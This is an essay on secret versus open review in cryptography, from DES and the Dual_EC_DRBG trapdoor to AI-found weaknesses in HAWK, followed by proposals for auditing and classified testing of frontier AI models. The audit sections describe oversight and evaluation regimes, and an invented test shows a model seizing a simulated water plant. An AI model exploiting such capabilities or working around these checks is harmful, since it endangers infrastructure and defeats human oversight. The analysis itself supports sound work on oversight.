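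## Secret and open review of cryptography, from DES to 2026

Cryptographers have argued about secret and open review for fifty years, and we now know how several of their disputes turned out. The secret reviewer was usually the NSA, which breaks other countries' codes and also helps protect American ones. When it advised on a new standard, outsiders often couldn't tell whether it was trying to strengthen the standard or weaken it.

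### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, asked for a cipher to protect sensitive but unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The government published the design in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

Critics distrusted two features of DES. The first was its S-boxes, eight tables of numbers that the cipher uses to scramble small groups of bits. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers, and critics worried that the tables might hide a weakness known only to the NSA. The second was the length of the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message. The key was 56 bits long, which allows 2^56 possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1977, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that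 a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day.

The S-boxes turned out to strengthen DES. In 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. If the S-boxes turn some differences into others more often than chance would, the pattern reveals parts of the key. DES resisted this surprisingly well, far better than the same cipher with random S-boxes. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers at IBM, explained why in 1994. IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. After talks with the NSA, the company kept its design reasoning secret, because explaining it would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

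It is unclear how much credit the NSA deserves. An internal history that the agency released decades later states that it helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes, but members of the IBM team gave conflicting accounts. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that worked better against DES than Biham and Shamir's. The experts who had worked on DES in secret either missed this attack or chose not to deal with it.

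The critics were right about the key. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The committee cleared the agency of wrongdoing but published only an unclassified summary, so outsiders couldn't check the evidence. The NSA later wrote in its own history that IBM had wanted a 64-bit key, the agency had wanted 48 bits, and they had compromised on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. The machine could have tried every 56-bit key in about nine days. Trying every 64-bit key would have taken it more than six years, and every 48-bit key less than an hour.

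### A random number generator with a trapdoor

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can often work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. The NSA had written one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the others.

The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it does two things:

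next secret number = x(sP)

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

Here x(…) means the first coordinate of a point. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person sees an output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. The attacker can now predict everything the generator will produce, using the next output to check which of the 65,536 guesses was right. Nobody knows a practical way to find d from P and Q alone. But whoever chose the points could have picked Q and d first and calculated P from them.

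Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of planting a trapdoor, which they could have proved only by producing d. NIST left the method in the standard for another six years.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA effort to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. NIST quickly advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later withdrew it. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. Cook (2026) states in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA inserted a backdoor, and most cryptographers agree. The NSA has never confirmed this, but its research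 director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method after outsiders found the possible trapdoor.

It is also hard to keep others from taking over a trapdoor. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper discovered that intruders had altered its firewall code. They had replaced Juniper's value for Q with one that would have let whoever chose it read traffic that the firewalls encrypted.

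NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review how it had come to rely on the NSA. The panel recommended in 2014 that NIST hire more cryptographers of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST still has to consult the NSA by law.

### The open competition for AES

By then NIST had already chosen a cipher through open review. In 1997 it announced a public competition to replace DES. It accepted 15 designs, published them with their designers' reasoning and invited anyone to attack them. Rival teams had a strong incentive to find flaws, and researchers broke one candidate, Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA, during the conference at which its designers presented it. NIST cut the list to five and in October 2000 chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

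The NSA also reviewed the five finalists and judged all of them secure enough for unclassified government data, but the choice among them didn't depend on reasons that only the NSA knew. In 2003 the government approved AES for top secret information. That is better evidence of the agency's confidence than any statement, because a hidden weakness would have put the government's own secrets at risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that AES has withstood every significant attack so far, including a substantial amount of secret testing by the NSA.

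### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Another suspicion about the NSA turned out to be mostly unfounded. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Software derives each curve by putting a long number, called a "seed", through a standard scrambling function. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency had secretly known that some rare curves were weak, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

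The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who recalled making the seeds from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't remember the exact words, and nobody managed to guess them. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model took under half an hour to find that the seeds had actually come from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock in 1997 or 1998.

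In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports writing his own version of the program and getting the same seeds. He also calculated how much room this left the NSA to cheat. If the agency could choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most developed theory of how it might have rigged the curves required 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Trying a thousand different generators as well would have added only 10 bits.

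The program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda still can't explain why someone skipped the rest. His estimate already allows generously for this. Most researchers trusted the curves anyway, but he thinks the speculation damaged confidence in a sound system. The NSA could have prevented the speculation with a sentence of explanation in 2000, but by the time people pressed for one, the agency's employee misremembered it.

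### HAWK

The open process has also had failures. In 2022 NIST asked for new signature schemes that would stay secure against quantum computers, which could break most of those in use. It later chose nine candidates, including HAWK, for a third round of evaluation. In *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a thread on a public mailing list, John Preuß Mattsson quotes NIST's view that HAWK's relatively novel security assumptions needed "a more complete understanding".

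HAWK had withstood two years of expert review when one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and verify a much better attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

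HAWK's security rests on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but they had not established whether anyone could find one. The model found one, and *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can then recover the key by finding shortest vectors in a lattice with about half as many dimensions as before. The computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so HAWK, whose main attraction had been its small keys, would need keys twice as large for the same security.

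Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), a company newsletter, reports that another cryptographer checked the result within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement.

Two years of open review had missed a flaw that, according to Green, took only a more thorough use of known mathematical tools to find. Publication doesn't guarantee that enough capable people will look. But the model could attack HAWK only because the designers had published it, and the attack came before anyone relied on HAWK. The public could also check the attack by running the code, although hardly anyone outside Anthropic could use the unreleased model that found it.

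Attacks that are too slow to run are harder to check. The same model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident it was right. If AI produces many such results, the number of people able to check them may limit open review.

### The pause in cryptography research

Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the attack put no one's data at risk. Later in 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use.

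Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, and that the findings didn't affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms.

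It doesn't mention a pause either. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, with Anthropic doing so as early as October. The agency was also considering three restrictions: people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results, and companies would limit what commercial users could do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that it is unclear whether every company complied, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

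That fear is reasonable, because organisations need years to replace their encryption, and an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them once a method becomes available. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts part of this. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. If others are going to find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would have fixed them. Goldwasser has a commercial interest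 in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The companies cited Goldwasser approvingly in their statement, which is hard to reconcile with the reported pause.

Her distinction helps separate the NSA's ideas. Delaying publication of an attack until people can protect themselves is ordinary practice, and Anthropic did it with HAWK. A clearance requirement is much harder to defend. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Biham and Shamir are Israeli, Matsui is Japanese, and the designers of AES are Belgian, so a similar rule in earlier decades could have shut out many of the people who did the most to test and improve American standards.

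Giving a codebreaking agency the first look creates a different problem, because the agency would learn of each weakness before the people exposed to it and might prefer to use it for a while. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret, which preserved an American advantage for about 16 years. During that time, other designers built ciphers without knowing about the attack.

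### How far the comparison with AI goes

DES is good evidence that experts working in secret can be well ahead of everyone else and put their knowledge to good use. But three times the NSA or its partners published numbers without explaining how they had chosen them, and each time outsiders suspected that the choice deliberately hid a weakness.

| Unexplained numbers | Published | What outsiders eventually learned |
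|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | 1975 | They resisted an attack that the public didn't know about (1990 to 1994) |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | 2000 | They came from an ordinary random number generator (2026) |
| Points in Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006 | They very probably concealed a trapdoor (2013) |

The suspicion was wrong twice and very probably right once, and people waited between seven and 26 years to find out. They could not have relied on the NSA's reputation, because it was behind both the good case and the bad one. The NSA now decides which AI models count as dangerous, using a threshold that outsiders can't inspect.

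Publication helped with questions that didn't depend on motives. Anyone could count the bits in a DES key, and outsiders took only about a year to find the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The response failed in 2007 because NIST had the warning and kept the method, and more outside researchers would not have fixed that.

The comparison with AI fails in an important respect, however. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a good cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. NIST could therefore publish all 15 AES candidates without giving anyone a dangerous capability. Publishing a frontier model's weights would hand over the capability, so nobody can safely post a powerful hacking model online and invite everyone to find its faults, as NIST did with the AES candidates.

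A model's test results are more like an attack on a cipher than like the cipher itself. Some, like the attack on HAWK, are safe to publish because nobody depends on what they break. Others would give criminals a working method, and the case for delaying their publication is as strong as it is for the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found.

Cryptographers also have more time than people who test AI models, and what they examine changes less. They had just over two years to examine the AES candidates before NIST chose one, and the winning algorithm has not changed since, so every failed attack in the past 25 years is still evidence that it is secure. AI companies replace their best models within months, and a year of failed attempts to break one model may be weak evidence that the next is secure.

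## Proposals to divide the work between cleared bodies and open research

Most findings about a dangerous model can be published safely in part. For example, a tester can usually reveal that a model broke into a simulated bank without revealing how. Several proposals would divide the work in roughly this way, with a few trusted examiners handling the sensitive material and everyone else getting something they can use or check. The proposals differ in who picks the examiner, who pays, what the examiner sees, what the public learns and what happens if a company refuses.

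### Federal research centres as assessors

Mingyan Liu, whose memo for the Federation of American Scientists criticised the NSA's double role, wants to bring outside assessors into the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. She proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which are typically run by universities or nonprofits and work mainly for the government. The four she suggests, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, already do classified work on cybersecurity or machine learning.

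The full memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, describes five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns it to a centre, and the developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps the full logs and code.
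4. The centre sends the government a classified report. For each standard, the verdict is "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

Liu borrows this structure from FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write a security report and a government official decides whether to accept the risk. The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea, because testers who can only pass or fail a model can't express doubt in their verdict. The saved logs would also let another cleared team reanalyse the results.

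The centres would be independent of AI companies, whose money they couldn't accept, but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would fund them. They would also apply the agencies' benchmark instead of writing their own. If the benchmark were outdated, a centre could say so in its report, which only officials would read.

The public part of the plan concerns the trusted partners who get early access to a model. NIST would invite comments and then publish criteria for choosing them. An applicant such as a water company would have to explain what it needed the model for, protect its access and log its use. Any commercial advantage it gained should be in proportion to the public benefit. Being a customer of the developer would no longer be enough, whereas the government has apparently been drawing its partners from customer lists.

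The plan doesn't include a public summary of the verdicts, and it gives academics outside the centres nothing to examine. Developers could still refuse to take part. Liu thinks more of them would volunteer if an outside assessor made the test more credible.

### Auditing at four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, examine a whole AI company, including its security, its in-house use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The auditors would also cover more kinds of harm than the classified tests do, such as harm from chatbots that encourage addiction or self-harm.

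Each audit would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4, describing how much confidence readers can have in its conclusion about, for example, a company's claim that its filters stop 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. The levels that Charnock and colleagues derived from the EU Code instead describe what an evaluator gets to see.

- At AAL-1, the auditor mostly tests the product and relies on information from the company. If the auditor sends 300 such requests and none gets through, there is 95 per cent confidence that the filters miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar requests. But the auditor has to trust that customers get the same filters.
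- At AAL-2, the auditor also sees internal records and interviews staff, and might discover that the company switches the filters off for some large customers.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes even less on trust, and might collect the filter logs directly instead of accepting an extract.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out serious deception, such as forged logs or better filters that the company installed just for the audit.

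Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice. They recommend it for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. METR's later work inside Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, although METR still had to trust many of the company's measurements.

The public would get a summary or a redacted report. The full version would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator. Conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example when the company replaced its filters. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

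Brundage and colleagues want government buyers to require an audit, so companies that refused one could lose that business. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to get some of the auditing work.

### The White House Accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord they called "morally binding". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the four layers the accord requires of each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them independently, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

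Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

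The auditor has to determine whether the controls work as intended, so a company whose controls are intended to do little could pass easily. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who signed a contract on 31 December might have little to audit against until February.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might check controls it helped design. Desai's firm sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules on qualifications, but her criticism is correct. It matters more because none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's report.

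### A research API for academics

Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API that would give academics more access than customers get without letting them take a copy of the model's weights. They based the recommendation on interviews, a classification of the kinds of access, and a review of which kinds earlier researchers had used most.

Later experiments with planted flaws suggest that such an API should first let researchers have the model continue raw text outside the chat format and read a single hidden layer. The best tool in AuditBench needed only the first feature, and Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors got most of their benefit from the second. A company could offer both without giving anyone a copy of the model, but fine-tuning would need more caution.

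Bucknall and Trager asked what researchers should be able to see, but left open who qualifies and who pays. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act suggests a way to decide who qualifies, since it lets a public authority vet researchers. Public research funders could pay for the queries. The researchers would publish their own papers, after giving the company time to fix any dangerous faults. But a company could refuse to take part by not building the API the researchers need.

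### The terms side by side

| Question | Federal research centres | Assurance levels | White House Accord | Research API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the examiner? | The Defense Department | The company, under standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a friendly auditor | The company | Not settled, but a public authority could |
| Who pays? | The Defense Department | Probably the company, until someone develops an alternative | The company | Not settled, but public funders could |
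| What does the examiner see? | The model, in a secure environment | At AAL-2, internal records and staff as well as the models | Whatever the company agrees to show | More than a customer sees, but no copy of the weights |
| What does the public see? | The criteria for trusted partners | A summary or redacted report | Nothing, unless the company chooses | The researchers' papers |
| What if the company refuses? | No penalty | Possible loss of government contracts | Embarrassment | No penalty |

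A law could make refusal harder. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill described in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would introduce independent audits, security testing and transparency requirements for frontier systems. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee an independent auditor, since under Illinois's law the developer still hires the auditor.

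Tech Policy Press also suggests keeping the government's test questions classified while publishing a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Export controls on chips already work this way. A developer might stay just under a published limit on computing power, but this would do less harm than training on the test questions. The screen would have to change often, or it would miss small models that had become dangerous.

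### One finding, tested in parts

These proposals could be combined. In an invented example, Lincoln Laboratory tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. In 14 of 20 attempts, the model takes over the controls of a simulated water plant. The laboratory sends the NSA a classified report and the logs, with the verdict "exceeds threshold".

The government then publishes a one-page summary. It gives the score and the probable range of the true success rate, 46 to 88 per cent. The testers are highly confident that the model has this ability but much less confident that it could take over a real plant, because nobody was guarding the simulated one. The summary also includes the time the model needed, which was rarely less than an hour and usually about ten hours. It leaves out the software flaws that the model exploited.

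Academics can't check the score, but they can test whether extra time makes such a difference. They build a harmless network with fictional software and planted flaws, and give several open-weight models either one hour or ten hours to attack it. If the longer runs succeed much more often, the laboratory's account becomes more believable. If the models fail either way, the academics learn little, because the open-weight models may be less capable than the secret one. The most worrying result would be an open-weight model that did almost as well as the secret one, since anyone can download it. In that case, the academics should warn the government before publishing the details.

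Meanwhile, the Software Engineering Institute repeats the classified part. Its team first checks Lincoln Laboratory's logs for mistakes like the setup error in UK AISI's test. It then builds its own simulated plants and makes another 20 attempts with the same version of the model. Both teams should agree beforehand on how large a difference between their scores would count as a disagreement. If the true success rate were the same in both tests, a second score of 9 out of 20 would not be very surprising, but a score of 5 would need an explanation.

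Outsiders could learn a lot if the teams agreed. In the earlier example about METR, one report raised the probability of a claim from 30 to 63 per cent. A second report that agreed, from an equally good evaluator, would raise it to 87 per cent if the two teams made their mistakes independently. But if the Software Engineering Institute borrowed Lincoln Laboratory's simulation, both could be wrong for the same reason.

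The procedure could stall at every step:

| Step | What could go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | The developer refuses, or sends it a few days before launch | A legal duty to submit models by a certain stage |
| Publishing the summary | Officials classify all of it, or the company objects | A deadline, with written reasons for any delay |
| The academics' test | The summary is too vague to test, or nobody pays | A contact on the cleared team, and small grants |
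| The second cleared test | The Defense Department won't fund it, or the company has withdrawn the model | Money set aside in advance, and an archived copy |
| The government's decision | The NSA director takes no action | A public yes or no |

The summary is probably the weakest point of the proposals, because officials who dislike a finding could withhold it without disputing it. The White House has reportedly already halted CAISI's public reports, and none of the proposals sets a deadline for publishing a result.

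Time is also short. If Lincoln Laboratory took the EU Code's 20 business days, it would use 28 of the 30 calendar days the executive order allows. The second team would have to work at the same time as the first or finish after the model's release to trusted partners.

### Finding enough evaluators

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have ties to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from frontier companies. Other people in the field told Axios that AI research has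 always been a small world and that former company staff are well suited to the work.

Using outsiders would create different problems. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems, but their wish to keep their clients could make them lenient. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. They would have the skills, but also good reasons to exaggerate a rival's faults or steal its secrets.

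Liu would use people who already have clearances. She estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years, including building the facilities and writing the reports. That is under 1 per cent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department assign to such centres. But that limit covers all kinds of research staff, and few of them may be able to test a frontier model. Demand could also grow quickly, because six companies each releasing five models a year would use up all 30 evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under the Commerce Department, which could compete with industry for staff more easily than a government office can.

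Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting organisations combine their expertise, and requiring a waiting period for anyone moving between AI companies and auditors. The waiting period would reduce conflicts of interest but worsen the shortage of specialists at first. The Accord avoids the shortage by accepting almost any "auditor or evaluator", which is also its main weakness. Desai would pair technical testers with professional auditors, who know how to examine records and controls but not necessarily a model's behaviour. A research API would need the fewest new specialists because academics could use it without leaving their universities.

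### Auditors paid by the audited

An auditor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on that company. Environmental audits provide good evidence of this. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then falsely passed far fewer factories, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI company.

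Liu's plan avoids company money, but the centres would depend on the Defense Department for their next task. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for an urgent search for other ways to pay them. They also want a body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Congress created that board in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron.

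The Accord relies on an independent board committee to receive the auditor's report. Directors may be harder to fool than outsiders, but they have a duty to the company, and bad news could hurt its share price. Academics with access to a research API would mostly be paid by universities, although a company could withdraw any free credits it gave them.

A central fund would suit the Accord well. The six companies could pay into it in proportion to their size, and an outside body could assign the auditors, so no auditor would have to please a particular company to get more work.

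### Cost and delay

Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, though she wants the Defense Department to make a formal estimate. At the annual spending she suggests after the first year, each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million. That is small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, but the first year alone would cost at least three times CAISI's annual budget.

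Liu argues against giving the money to CAISI because it has too few staff to finish evaluations within 30 days and efforts to increase its budget have failed. This isn't very convincing, because her own plan also needs new money. Her better reason is that the order gives the authority to national security agencies, which are unlikely to hand classified work to a more public body. She also offers a cheaper one-year pilot.

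Brundage and colleagues would save time by automating routine checks and reserving deep reviews for slower-moving matters and for major events, such as a new release or a serious accident. The Accord should cause little delay because a company can release a model before its auditor has finished. A research API might be expensive to build, but companies wouldn't have to postpone a release for it.

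### When access becomes a privilege

Organisations that get access early gain experience and contacts that help them qualify again. Liu gives the example of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a federal partnership that began in 2021 without clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The responsible agency's advisory committee later told it to clarify the requirements.

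Her remedy is to publish the criteria for trusted partners and reassess the partners periodically. Smaller organisations could then see which requirements they didn't meet. But she doesn't propose a way for new assessors to qualify, and a university without secure facilities would have little chance. Brundage and colleagues' accreditation scheme would be open to more organisations, with several tiers and specialties. Revoking accreditation would remove bad auditors but wouldn't help a new group get its first audit.

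The Accord has no official tiers, but companies will probably hire auditors they already know. Desai also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers, and wants the requirements to match the risk. Vetting for a research API is likely to favour rich universities, as vetting does elsewhere.

Published criteria are necessary but probably not enough, because established organisations will usually meet them best. One solution is to reserve a fifth of the places for qualified newcomers and choose among them by lottery. Connections wouldn't help anyone win one of these places, and the organisers could compare the newcomers' findings with those of the established groups.
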